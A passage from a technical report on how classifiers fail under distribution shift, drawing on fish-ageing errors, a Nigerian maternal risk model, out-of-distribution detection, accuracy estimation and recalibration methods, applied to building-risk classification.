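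They then simulated 24 years of a fish stock whose true condition they knew. They applied the matrix for scales to the ages from the first 18 years, and the matrix for otoliths, which added scatter but no bias, to the ages from the last six. They ran the assessment on the distorted data and compared its estimates with the truth, repeating the exercise 100 times for each set of assumptions.

| Estimated quantity | Bias, depending on the assumptions |
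|---|---|
| Average recruitment before fishing began | +10% to more than +200% |
| Spawning stock as a share of its unfished size | −20% to more than +100% |
| Fishing mortality in the last year | −15% to more than +150% |

Most of the errors were overestimates, and they generally made the stock look healthier than it was. If the true spawning stock is 20% of its unfished size, a bias of +100% raises the estimate to 40%, which could determine whether a fishery is closed or left open. The same wrong ages also tended to make estimates of fishing mortality too high, which taken alone would call for caution.

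The bias also depended on which fish the gear caught. Estimates of recruitment and the state of the stock were more biased when the gear missed many of the oldest fish. A wrong assumption about the gear could hide the ageing error or add to it.

Real fisheries have had this problem. Henríquez and colleagues cite research that links ageing error to overly optimistic catch limits for cod in the eastern Baltic, and other work that attributes the collapse of cisco, a Great Lakes fish, partly to underestimating the fish's age from their scales. The Baltic study, Reeves's *A simulation study of the implications of age-reading errors for stock assessment*, found that the errors shifted the absolute estimates of both fishing mortality and spawning stock.

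Human readers made all of these ageing errors, but neural networks make a similar mistake even on fish from the population they were trained on. The halibut networks trained and tested on Icelandic images underestimated the ages of older fish, and so did the Pacific halibut model. When Hutniczak tried to correct this by giving the rare old ages more weight in training, the overall RMSE rose from 1.8 to 5.2 years. The toothfish results are a fair guide to the direction of the networks' error, but probably not to its size.

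They are less informative about the Norwegian network in Iceland, which overestimated the ages of fish. Ordoñez and colleagues did not run its ages through a stock assessment, and they warn that large ageing errors might hardly change the assessment, while small ones might change it a great deal. As with buildings, the evidence for each half of the chain comes from separate studies.

### A maternal risk model in Nigeria

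*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study from the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies* that tested a model on patients from a new population and measured its calibration. The model uses age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose, temperature and three quantities calculated from these measurements to predict which pregnant women are at high risk. It combines three kinds of classifier, using logistic regression to weigh their outputs. The researchers developed it on Asian benchmark data and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria.

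| Measure | Benchmark data | Nigerian hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| High-risk women found, with 20% false alarms | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 4.5 points | 23.4 points |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen high-risk woman gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who is not at high risk. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The fall to 0.865 would matter in a clinic, even though that value would look respectable in many papers. The row below it shows that if staff accept false alarms for 20% of the women who aren't at high risk, the model misses about 26 of every 100 high-risk women instead of about four.

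Calibration deteriorated much more than ranking did. A small sample exaggerates expected calibration error, because chance alone produces gaps between predicted and observed rates. With 382 records in ten equal groups, chance would account for about six points at most, so most of the 23 points must be real. The measure is unsigned, so it does not show whether the predicted risks were too high or too low.

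The results were worst in the third of women with the highest blood glucose. AUROC there was 0.581, with a confidence interval from 0.430 to 0.732 that includes 0.5, the value for random guessing. The model also raised a false alarm for two-thirds of the women who were not at high risk. Some loss of ranking ability is expected in any such group, since glucose can't do much to separate women who all have high levels of it. The false alarms are more informative, because they may mean that high glucose was a stronger sign of high risk in the training data than in these hospitals, which would be meaning shift. That could happen if one clinic measures glucose before meals and another after them.

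The choice of training data also made a large difference. Models trained on one public collection had an AUROC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while those trained on another had 0.816. Plain logistic regression held up better than the more complex combination. A developer choosing by benchmark score alone would have learned neither of these things.

Duplicate records can also make benchmark scores too high, because a random split puts copies of the same record in both the training and test sets. The researchers removed 1,987 duplicates before they began. *Maternal health risk prediction in Bangladesh using machine learning* found 562 repeated readings in a dataset of only 1,014 records.

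### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

Like average precision, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high when the probabilities are badly wrong. Class-mix shift can cause this because it multiplies every patient's correct odds by the same factor, which changes the correct probabilities but not their order.

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in a hospital where 27% of women develop a certain complication. It is then used in a new hospital where only 8.5% do, and where every woman's odds are a quarter of what they would be in the first. These are invented results for 1,000 women in the new hospital.

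| Predicted risk | Women | Actual risk | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 1.3% | 7 |
| 25% | 300 | 7.7% | 23 |
| 60% | 200 | 27% | 55 |

AUROC is 0.80 in both hospitals. In the new one, however, the model predicts 220 complications and only 85 occur.

This matters as soon as a doctor uses a threshold to decide whom to treat. Suppose the benefit of treating a woman who needs it is four times the harm of treating one who doesn't. Treatment is then worthwhile when the risk is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Doctors who follow the model treat the 500 women with predicted risks of 25% and 60%. Of these, 78 need the treatment and 422 do not. If each necessary treatment counts as +4 and each unnecessary one as −1, the result is 312 − 422 = −110, which is worse than treating nobody.

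With the correct probabilities, only the 200 women in the last row are above the threshold, and the result is 220 − 145 = +75. The model ranked patients well enough to help them, but its incorrect probabilities made it harmful. In a hospital where complications are more common than in the training data, the model instead underestimates risk, and women who need treatment fall below the threshold.

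A model can have the same problem even when it seems to transfer well. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model that predicts delirium, a state of acute confusion. The model kept its strong accuracy when a second hospital used it live without retraining, but it raised so many false alarms that they threatened to burden the nurses. Wrong probabilities are one possible cause. Another is that most patients don't develop delirium, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

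The same distinction applies to buildings. A city that can afford to inspect 500 buildings only needs a classifier that ranks the weakest ones first. An insurer adds up probabilities or counts the buildings above a cut-off, so its total can be far off even if the ranking is perfect.

### Practices that building-risk work could adopt

Ageing laboratories keep collections of reference otoliths. New readers train on them, and experienced readers reread them periodically to check whether their readings have drifted. A second reader usually checks about 20% of the specimens. The equivalent for building risk would be a few hundred buildings in each country where engineers have confirmed the structure from drawings or by opening up a wall. Every surveyor and every new classifier could then label the same buildings.

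Readers can agree and still be wrong, so fisheries scientists also look for physical evidence of age. Nuclear tests left radioactive carbon in the sea, and fish took it up in their otoliths, which gives a date independent of the rings. For Pacific halibut, this method showed that ring counts are unbiased. In an older method, researchers injected tagged fish with an antibiotic that leaves a mark in the otolith. When the fish were recaptured, the researchers compared the number of rings beyond the mark with the years since the injection, which revealed biases among the readers. Most building classifiers have had no such test, because their labels come from people looking at façades.

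Laboratories in different countries also compare their readings of the same images. In 2026 ICES, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, reported on such an exercise for megrim, a flatfish, meant to resolve differences between readers from the countries that catch it. AIODP (2024), a European data project, plans to enter an ageing algorithm in a similar exercise and report how its precision and bias compare with those of expert readers. Building surveyors from several countries could do the same with a shared set of street photographs to find where two countries use one name for different structures.

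The ageing-error matrix is probably the most useful practice to copy. Henríquez and colleagues needed only 392 fish to build one, and including it in the stock assessment reduced the bias and made the estimates more precise. The matrix was weakest for the oldest fish, because the sample didn't cover the whole range of ages and the team had to extrapolate the spread of the readings from fish aged 5 to 11. For buildings, the equivalent mistake would be to check hundreds of ordinary houses and hardly any of the rare, weak types that cause much of the loss.

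Reviewers often find that medical models have had no external validation, which means testing on patients from elsewhere. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) compares 41 studies, only nine of which had an external validation. When researchers do test their models again, many score lower. *ICU Delirium Prediction Models* (2019) found 15 models with an AUROC of at least 0.75 in development. Researchers had tested ten of them on separate patients, and only four stayed above that level.

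The fertility review also found that AUROC was much higher in studies that didn't say when during treatment the prediction would be made. The difference was large enough to raise a score from 0.75 to 0.90, whereas external validation had no clear effect once the review allowed for this. Leaving out the timing is a warning sign that readers can check for without new data, since such models may be using information that a doctor would not yet have. A building classifier could have the same fault if it relies on tax records or survey notes that don't exist in the target city.

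Medical researchers have also refined the test that leaves whole places out of the training data. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) used births from 20 hospitals and set aside whole hospitals, with about a quarter of the patients, for testing. The training and test sets each included more than one hospital at each of three levels of care, so that no single hospital could decide the result. Developers who hold out whole cities could likewise include more than one from each building tradition and report calibration for each city separately.

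## Checking for unfamiliar cases without local labels

Before anyone has inspected a building in the target city, an analyst usually has the classifier, labelled photographs from the training city and unlabelled photographs from the target city. The analyst can use these to check whether a building looks unlike the training examples, check whether the city as a whole looks different, and estimate how accurate the classifier might be there. Researchers have tried all three on satellite or aerial images, with mixed results. No check based on photographs alone can detect meaning shift.

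### Scores for a single building

Out-of-distribution detection gives each case a score for how unlike the training examples it is, and flags every case beyond a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, which this literature calls maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x)

A low maximum predicted probability suggests that a case is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that correct predictions tend to have higher maximum probabilities than wrong predictions or predictions on images from outside the training distribution. The score takes almost no extra computation, but it misses confident misclassifications because their maximum probabilities are high.

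The energy score also uses the overall level of the class scores, which softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T ln Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

Here zₖ is the score of class k, and T is a constant that can be set to 1. Familiar cases should have low energy, because training tends to lower the energy of the training examples. The imaginary brick house in Santiago had scores of 5, 2, 1.5 and 0, which give an energy of −5.1. A house with scores of 2, −1, −1.5 and −3 would get the same 92% confidence but an energy of −2.1. In an example from the paper, a network gave 100% confidence to a familiar image and 99% to an image of a house number, which belonged to none of its classes, but the energies were −11.2 and −7.1.

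Two other scores use the network's features, the list of numbers it computes from an image just before the class scores. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features h(x) are from the nearest class average, relative to how widely the training examples spread in each direction:

d(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

μ_c is the average feature list of class c, and the covariance matrix Σ describes the spread. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within each class. A building that is two units from the average on the first feature has a distance of (2/2)² = 1, while one that is two units away on the second has a distance of (2/0.5)² = 16.

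This measure assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that the features of a real network failed a statistical test of that assumption. They scaled every feature list to length one and used the distance to the k-th closest training example:

rₖ(x) = ‖ h(x)/‖h(x)‖ − z₍ₖ₎ ‖

z₍ₖ₎ is the scaled feature list of that example. With 50,000 training images in ten classes, they set k to 50. A large k prevents one odd or mislabelled training photograph from making a strange building look familiar.

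The usual threshold for any of these scores is the value that accepts 95% of cases from the training population. This sets the false alarm rate at 5% for familiar cases but doesn't show how many unfamiliar ones the score will catch.

### Comparing whole populations

The mix of buildings can differ between two places even if every building looks ordinary. In the earlier class-mix example, one type of façade appeared on 42% of the buildings in the training city and 14% in the target district. With 100 random photographs from each place, the 28-point difference would be more than four times its standard error, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

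A two-sample test applies the same reasoning to the network's features. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one feature at a time and finds the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative shares:

D = max_t | F_training(t) − F_target(t) |

F(t) is the share of photographs in which the feature's value is at or below t. Other tests, such as maximum mean discrepancy, compare all the features at once. The analyst can find out how large a gap chance can produce by shuffling the photographs between the two samples many times and recalculating the gap each time. An analyst who tests 500 features separately at the 5% level should expect about 25 false alarms, so they need a stricter level for each test.

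Another option is to train a second classifier to predict which city a photograph comes from. The analyst trains it on some of the photographs, labeled by city, and tests it on the rest. With equal numbers from each city, an accuracy near 50% means that this classifier cannot tell the two cities apart. If the accuracy is high, the photographs it most confidently assigns to the target city help show what is different.

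Both methods also pick up harmless differences. A classifier could separate two cities perfectly using only differences in the camera, the season or the number plates on parked cars. In a sample of a million buildings, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the size of the difference is more informative than the p-value.

### Tests on satellite and aerial images

*Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) introduces TARDIS, a method for detecting unfamiliar images. It takes a trained network, some of the network's training images and a batch of images from the new place. For each image, it records the network's internal activations, the numbers computed at one of its layers, and then groups all the images into many small clusters by these activations. If training images make up less than a set share of a cluster, such as 10%, TARDIS gives every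 image in that cluster the provisional label "unfamiliar". It then trains a second classifier, a logistic regression, on these labels to score new images.

The researchers tested TARDIS in 17 setups, using the xBD collection of disaster images and EuroSAT, which has 27,000 satellite images of Europe in ten land-use classes. Seven setups tested a network on images from a different place, time or disaster than its training data. Each of the other ten left one land-use class out of the training data to see whether TARDIS could recognise images of that class as unfamiliar. AUROC is the probability that an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one. The last column is the share of familiar images that TARDIS flags at a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

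| Target images | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flood in the American Midwest, after training on a flood in Nepal | 1.00 | 1% |
| Earthquake in Mexico, after training on a hurricane | 0.94 | 19% |
| Eastern Europe, after training on western Europe | 0.89 | 37% |
| Unseen class: sea and lakes | 1.00 | 0% |
| Unseen class: residential areas | 0.82 | 43% |
| Unseen class: highways | 0.56 | 88% |

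Across all ten unseen classes, AUROC averages 0.875 and the false alarm rate averages 34%. A separate table in the paper comparing TARDIS with five other methods gives 0.95 and 16% for the same ten setups, so TARDIS's apparent lead over several of those methods is doubtful.

For highways, TARDIS did little better than guessing. Even a classifier trained with the correct origin of every image reached an AUROC of only 0.63, so the activations contained little information that distinguished highways from other classes. This could be because images of highways also contain fields and buildings, as images of other classes do. Houses with unlisted wall materials pose a similar problem.

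These tests measure how well TARDIS recognises where an image came from or that its class is new, not whether the network's output was wrong. The researchers also applied TARDIS to a model that outlines farm fields, using 1,200 satellite images from random places around the world. TARDIS mostly flagged deserts and polar regions, which is sensible for a model trained on farmland, but the researchers had no labels there to check how well the model had done.

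In *SHRUG-FM*, Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025) tested whether unfamiliarity predicts failure. They adapted a network pretrained on satellite images from 250,000 locations to map burn scars, floods and landslides. For each image, SHRUG-FM computes three kinds of signal: how unusual the location's elevation, land cover and other physical characteristics are compared with the pretraining locations, how far the image's features are from those of the pretraining images, and how much several versions of the adapted network disagree. A small decision tree combines the signals and either keeps the map or passes it to a person. The tree learns from labelled examples of the same task, but the method needs no labels for the images it screens.

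A map counted as a failure if its F1 score, which penalises both missed and falsely marked areas, was below 0.6 (0.5 for landslides). The table shows how many maps failed among the half that each method kept.

| Maps kept | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 21% | 53% |
| Half with the smallest feature distance | 24% | 21% | 56% |
| Half with the least disagreement | 14% | 11% | 41% |
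| Half chosen by SHRUG-FM | 9% | 11% | 43% |

For floods and landslides, selecting maps by feature distance was no better than keeping half of them at random. Disagreement between networks was much more useful, and SHRUG-FM clearly improved on it only for burn scars. The landslide figures are very uncertain because there were only 68 test images, and a single map changes a failure rate in the kept half by three points. In one comparison on burn scars, leaving out the physical characteristics improved failure prediction, raising the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84.

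False alarms, the good maps that SHRUG-FM rejects, can also be calculated from the table. Of every 100 burn-scar maps, 33 fail and 67 are good. SHRUG-FM keeps 50, of which 4.5 fail, so the 50 it rejects include 28.5 failures and 21.5 good maps, or 32% of all the good maps. The same calculation gives 43% for floods and 39% for landslides. A city that inspected every rejected case would spend a large part of its inspection budget confirming correct results.

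In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compare scores for single aerial photographs with tests on groups of them. They trained networks to recognise types of scene in one collection and applied them to two others, using only classes that the collections shared. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections. Six single-image scores, including maximum softmax probability and Mahalanobis distance, distinguished that collection from the training collection with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. At the standard threshold, which correctly identifies 95% of the images from one collection, the scores misidentified 83% to 88% of the images from the other.

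Tests on groups of 16, 32 or 64 images generally detected the shift more often as the groups grew, and the Cramér–von Mises test detected it reliably even with 16. However, Almansour and Tonguz measured the share of shifted groups that each test detected, and a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. A user would also need to know how often each test raises an alarm for ordinary groups from the training collection.

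The weak single-image scores matter less than they seem to, because the network still classified 84% of the new images correctly. Even a perfect detector of new images would have flagged about five correct labels for every wrong one.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

On general image benchmarks, the choice of score depends on what the unfamiliar cases look like. Sun, Ming and colleagues used a network trained on images of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and set each score's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that also passed, so lower is better.

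| Score | House numbers | Photographs of places | Average over five collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 60% | 62% | 58% |
| Energy | 54% | 43% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9% | 84% | 38% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 28% | 48% | 29% |

Mahalanobis distance was the best score for house numbers and the worst for places. An analyst who doesn't know what is unusual about the target city therefore can't know which score to choose, although nearest-neighbour distance never did as badly as the worst result among the other scores.

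*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better formulas will not solve this. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, which may be useless for recognising anything else. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it pictures of dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped because the network had not been trained to tell them apart, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

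They found the same problem in much larger networks. For each set of unfamiliar images, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no ordinary detector has. On difficult sets, even this classifier could not fully separate the two, so no score that uses those features could either. Choosing only the most useful features improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the best features for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

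Scores based on confidence or energy measure uncertainty about which listed class is right, not about whether the case belongs to the training population. Familiar photographs that contain several objects often get low confidence, while many images of unlisted things get high confidence. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

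Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar buildings could miss wrong labels used in a risk model and flag correct ones. A plastered masonry house may look entirely familiar and be misclassified, while a concrete block with rare tiles may look unfamiliar and still get the right class. Combining feature distance with confidence does not solve this, since a mislabeled building can be close to the training data and also have a high confidence score.

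The features may also change little when the images do. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, simulated clouds and other degradation in satellite and aerial images, then ran the images through 16 pretrained networks. The features of networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images moved less than those of networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, but lost just as much of the information needed for the task. A distance score could therefore stay low while the labels got worse.

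### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled photographs

An analyst can try to estimate the classifier's accuracy in the target city instead of looking for unfamiliar buildings. The obvious estimate is the classifier's average confidence there, which works only if the classifier is calibrated for that city.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed using a threshold instead. On held-out cases from the training population, they choose the confidence t for which

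share of cases with confidence below t = share of cases with a wrong label

The estimated error rate in the target population is then the share of its cases with confidence below t. Suppose the classifier gets 10% of held-out buildings wrong in the training city, and 10% of them have a confidence below 71%, so t is 71%. If 24% of the buildings in the target city are below t, the estimated accuracy there is 76%. This estimate is correct if the number of buildings below t equals the number misclassified, even if they aren't the same buildings. If the classifier makes many of its new errors with high confidence, the estimated accuracy will be too high.

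An analyst can also estimate the error rate by training two networks on the same data from different random starting points and measuring the share of target cases on which they disagree. This works if, for example, 70% of all such networks would classify a certain type of building as concrete and 70% of those buildings really are concrete, because a second network's prediction then matches the first's as often as the true label does. The method fails if the networks share a mistake. If both have learned that plaster means concrete, they will both classify every plastered masonry house as concrete, and the estimate will miss those errors.

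Garg and colleagues compared these methods on many collections after temperature scaling on the training population. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Target images | Average confidence | Agreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of land use | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| New photographs and drawings of ImageNet classes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
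| New kinds of object within 13 known classes | 21.6 | 20.6 | 10.3 |
| New kinds of object within 26 known classes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 20.1 |

The threshold method was the most accurate in every row, and its error of 2.7 points on satellite images is small enough to be useful. The last two rows are a warning for anyone classifying buildings, because they correspond to a classifier that learned the masonry class from brick terraces and then has to classify stone cottages. An estimate that is off by 10 or 20 points could make an unusable classifier look acceptable.

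Later methods keep the threshold idea but change the score or calibrate each class separately. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models to replace the missing labels, then applies a threshold to the result. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, which adjusts confidence separately for each class because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. This lets it estimate what share of each class the classifier finds, as well as overall accuracy. In tests on natural and medical images, MOVAL reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks.

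This is more useful for estimating losses, because the bias depends on which classes the classifier confuses. But MOVAL is designed mainly for changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner. Its class adjustments come from the training population, so they could be badly wrong in a city where masonry looks like the training city's concrete.

### Two cities with the same photographs

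Better networks and larger samples may improve all these methods, but without local labels they cannot detect a difference in accuracy between two cities with indistinguishable photographs. In the earlier example, plaster covers concrete in the first city, as in the training city, and masonry in the second. If 30% of the buildings in each city are plastered and the classifier does equally well on the rest, its accuracy is 30 percentage points higher in the first city than in the second.

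Any check that uses only the classifier, its training data and photographs from the target city has the same input in both cities, so it must give the same result, apart from chance. If it raises an alarm, that is a false alarm in the first city, and if it doesn't, it misses the problem in the second. An estimate of accuracy must be off by at least 15 points in one of them. This applies to every score, test and estimate in this section, and to any future method that uses only these inputs.

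Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, one can determine its accuracy in a target population only if the training data, the unlabelled target data and the assumptions about the shift allow just one relation between appearance and class. No method therefore works for every kind of shift. Even assuming input shift rather than class-mix shift can completely change the estimated accuracy.

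In the façade example, the classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the type of shift. Suppose the classifier can use only the façade. In the training city, 95% of the buildings with it and 69% of those without it are concrete, so the classifier labels every building as concrete. In the target district, only 14% of buildings have the façade. If this is input shift, the training city's percentages still apply and 73% of the labels are right. If it is class-mix shift, only 10% of the buildings are concrete, so 10% of the labels are right. The photographs are the same in both cases, so the classifier's average confidence is 73% either way. That matches its accuracy under input shift but is 63 percentage points too high under class-mix shift.

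Real cities probably never look identical, so when building practice differs, a population test would often detect some visible difference. But that difference might be in the trees, the cars or the light, and the test would give the same result if plaster still meant concrete. To find out whether it does, the analyst needs information from outside the photographs, such as a census of building materials, a local engineer's knowledge of when builders began to use concrete frames, or inspections of some of the buildings.

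| Kind of shift | Single-building scores | Population tests | Accuracy estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | Can reveal it if the network's features register the change | Often reveal it, even when each building looks only slightly different | Sometimes close, but poor for new kinds of building within a class |
| Class-mix shift | Usually miss it, because each building looks ordinary | Can reveal a change in how common each appearance is, but not its cause | Can be far out unless the method allows for the new mix |
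| Meaning shift | Cannot reveal it | Can reveal only other differences that come with it | Cannot reveal it |
| Unseen class | Can reveal it if the class looks distinctive to the network | Can reveal it if the class is common and distinctive | Miss confident errors on the new class |

### A procedure for a new city

The analyst should begin with the city as a whole, because comparing many photographs can detect differences too small to notice in one. A few hundred random photographs from each city are enough to train a first classifier to tell the cities apart. The test photographs should come from neighbourhoods left out of training, since houses on the same street tend to look alike. The analyst can also run the same comparison between two districts of the training city where the building classifier is known to work well. If the two cities are no easier to tell apart than the two districts,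 the visible shift is probably modest.

If the local photographs are easy to distinguish from the training photographs, the analyst should look at the ones that were easiest to identify. Differences in cropping, resolution or lighting can often be corrected. The otolith study, for example, scaled the ear bones in its images to the same height. The analyst then has to repeat the comparison on the corrected photographs. If the differences are in walls, roofs or building heights, a local engineer should assess them. The analyst should also compare the shares of each predicted class with a census, if there is one.

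Nearest-neighbour distance is a reasonable default score for single buildings, although the evidence does not favour one score everywhere. Disagreement between separately trained networks is a useful addition because it predicted failures better than distance did in the SHRUG-FM tests. To set the distance threshold, the analyst chooses an acceptable false alarm rate α. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sorts the distances of n reference cases in ascending order and uses the one at position n × (1 − α). With 2,000 reference photographs and a rate of 5%, that is the 1,900th distance. The reference photographs should be held-out ones from the training city, because the network has fitted its training photographs closely and a threshold based on them could be too low, producing more false alarms than intended.

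The right false alarm rate depends on how many inspections the city can afford. Suppose 500 of 10,000 buildings have rammed-earth walls, a type the classifier doesn't include, and the score flags 40% of them with a 5% false alarm rate. It flags 200 rammed-earth buildings and 475 others, so about 30% of inspections find a rammed-earth building, and 300 remain undetected. In total, 6.75% of buildings are flagged, slightly more than the 5% expected in the training city. A small excess of flags can therefore mean that many buildings fit none of the classifier's classes.

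Accuracy is best estimated last, once the analyst has some idea of what kind of shift is present. If the differences are mostly in image quality, the threshold method can give a useful first figure. If the class mix has changed or local builders use materials differently, its result should not be reported as the classifier's accuracy.

An alarm justifies holding back the affected labels, inspecting some of those buildings and looking for a cause. It does not show that the labels are wrong or which way the loss estimate is biased, so it does not justify adjusting the estimate. If most of the city triggers alarms, the analyst should not use the classifier there until local checks show that it works.

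A lack of alarms means only that the chosen features showed no difference at the chosen threshold. Some unflagged buildings still need inspection, including some classified with high confidence, because plastered masonry that looks just like the training city's concrete would be among them.

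## Recalibration, ensembles and abstention under shift

An analyst who cannot tell from photographs which labels are wrong would at least like the classifier's confidence to fall when its accuracy falls. Several methods try to achieve this by rescaling the probabilities, averaging several networks, withholding doubtful labels or giving a set of possible labels instead of one. Most work well on new buildings from the training city. In another city, each relies on an assumption about how the two cities differ, unless the analyst has labels from the new city.

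### One temperature for every building

Temperature scaling divides all of a case's class scores by the same number T before applying softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The developer picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out labelled cases. Setting T above 1 lowers confidence, and setting it below 1 raises confidence. For the brick house with scores of 5, 2, 1.5 and 0, a T of 2 lowers the confidence from 92% to 68%.

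Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's logits by a single number T fitted on held-out cases, often removes most of the overconfidence on new cases from the same population. In a 110-layer network that sorts images into a hundred classes, it cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix instead of a single number, overfitted the held-out images and raised ECE to 25.5 points. Both methods assume that the held-out cases and the later ones come from the same distribution. In a new city, T is right only if the classifier is as overconfident there as it was in the original population.

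Temperature scaling divides the scores by a positive number, which does not change their order, so the winning class stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because the scaling cannot reduce accuracy. For the same reason, it cannot correct the class totals. In the earlier example of a city with 10,000 buildings, 4,000 are masonry but the classifier labels only 2,700 as masonry at every temperature, so the loss estimate remains 14% too low.

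Adding up probabilities instead of counting labels helps only somewhat. With 95% confidence in every label, as in the earlier calculation, the loss estimate is still 12% too low. If the analyst fits the temperature T on labelled buildings from the target city, where the classifier is right 81% of the time, a T of about 2 lowers every confidence to 81%. The probabilities then add up to 0.19 × 7,300 + 0.81 × 2,700 = 3,574 masonry buildings. The loss estimate is still 5% too low, because concrete labels are right 78% of the time and masonry labels 89%, but a single temperature gives both the same confidence. If the analyst instead fits T in a training city where the classifier is right 90% of the time, the loss estimate is 9% too low.

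Vector scaling gives each class its own factor and shift, so it can change the predicted class. However, a shift fitted in the training city corrects the class totals for that city, and Guo and colleagues found that the fitted factors were nearly equal.

The choice of labels for fitting T also matters. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used images labelled by about 50 people each and pairs of sentences judged by 100. When Dogah fitted T to the majority answer, the classifiers remained too confident about cases on which people disagreed. The temperature that best matched the full spread of answers was 1.3 to 3.5 times as high. Using this higher temperature barely affected the quality of the probabilities for the images, which showed everyday objects, but had a much larger effect for the sentences. Façades that hide the structure may be closer to the ambiguous sentences,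 so a developer with several readers' labels for each building should keep them all.

### Averaging over several models

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The user averages their probabilities:

p(class k | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(class k | x)

M is the number of networks. If five networks give a house masonry probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 20% and 10%, the average is 60%, which rightly indicates that the training data leave the class uncertain. Averaging can also change the predicted class, but nothing in the method brings the class totals closer to those of the target city. Like the accuracy estimate based on disagreement, averaging doesn't detect mistakes that all the networks share.

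A Gaussian-process output layer gets a similar effect from one network. An ordinary output layer applies one fixed set of weights to the features. A Gaussian process instead gives each score a mean m and a variance v, and the variance is larger for features that the training examples cover poorly. With two classes, averaging over the possible scores gives approximately

p ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

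where m is now the mean margin between the classes. A mean margin of 3 gives 95% confidence if v is 0 and 73% if v is 20. This helps with a misclassified building only if its features are unusual. Plastered masonry that looks like the training city's concrete has a small variance and keeps its high confidence.

Developers can also try to prevent overconfidence during training. Xie and colleagues save the network at the early stage when it is best calibrated, then penalise later versions if their probabilities move away from those of the saved version. Their main tests used standard image and question datasets, so they provide little evidence about how the method would perform in a new region.

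### How the methods did on distorted images in 2019

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of such methods under shift. They distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. The table gives the median and upper-quartile ECE across the distorted versions, in percentage points.

| Images | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
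|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Ten classes, upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling did well under mild distortion but fell behind other methods as the distortion grew. Ensembles did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated, so the ensembles' advantage did not come just from having more parameters. Adding a Gaussian-process output layer did not clearly improve results on the ten-class images.

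Two other experiments were less encouraging. When the researchers replaced some input categories with random ones in a model that predicts ad clicks, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7 to 11.3 points. They also trained classifiers on the DNA of ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unseen classes. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were right.

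### Sixteen networks under cloud, noise and blur

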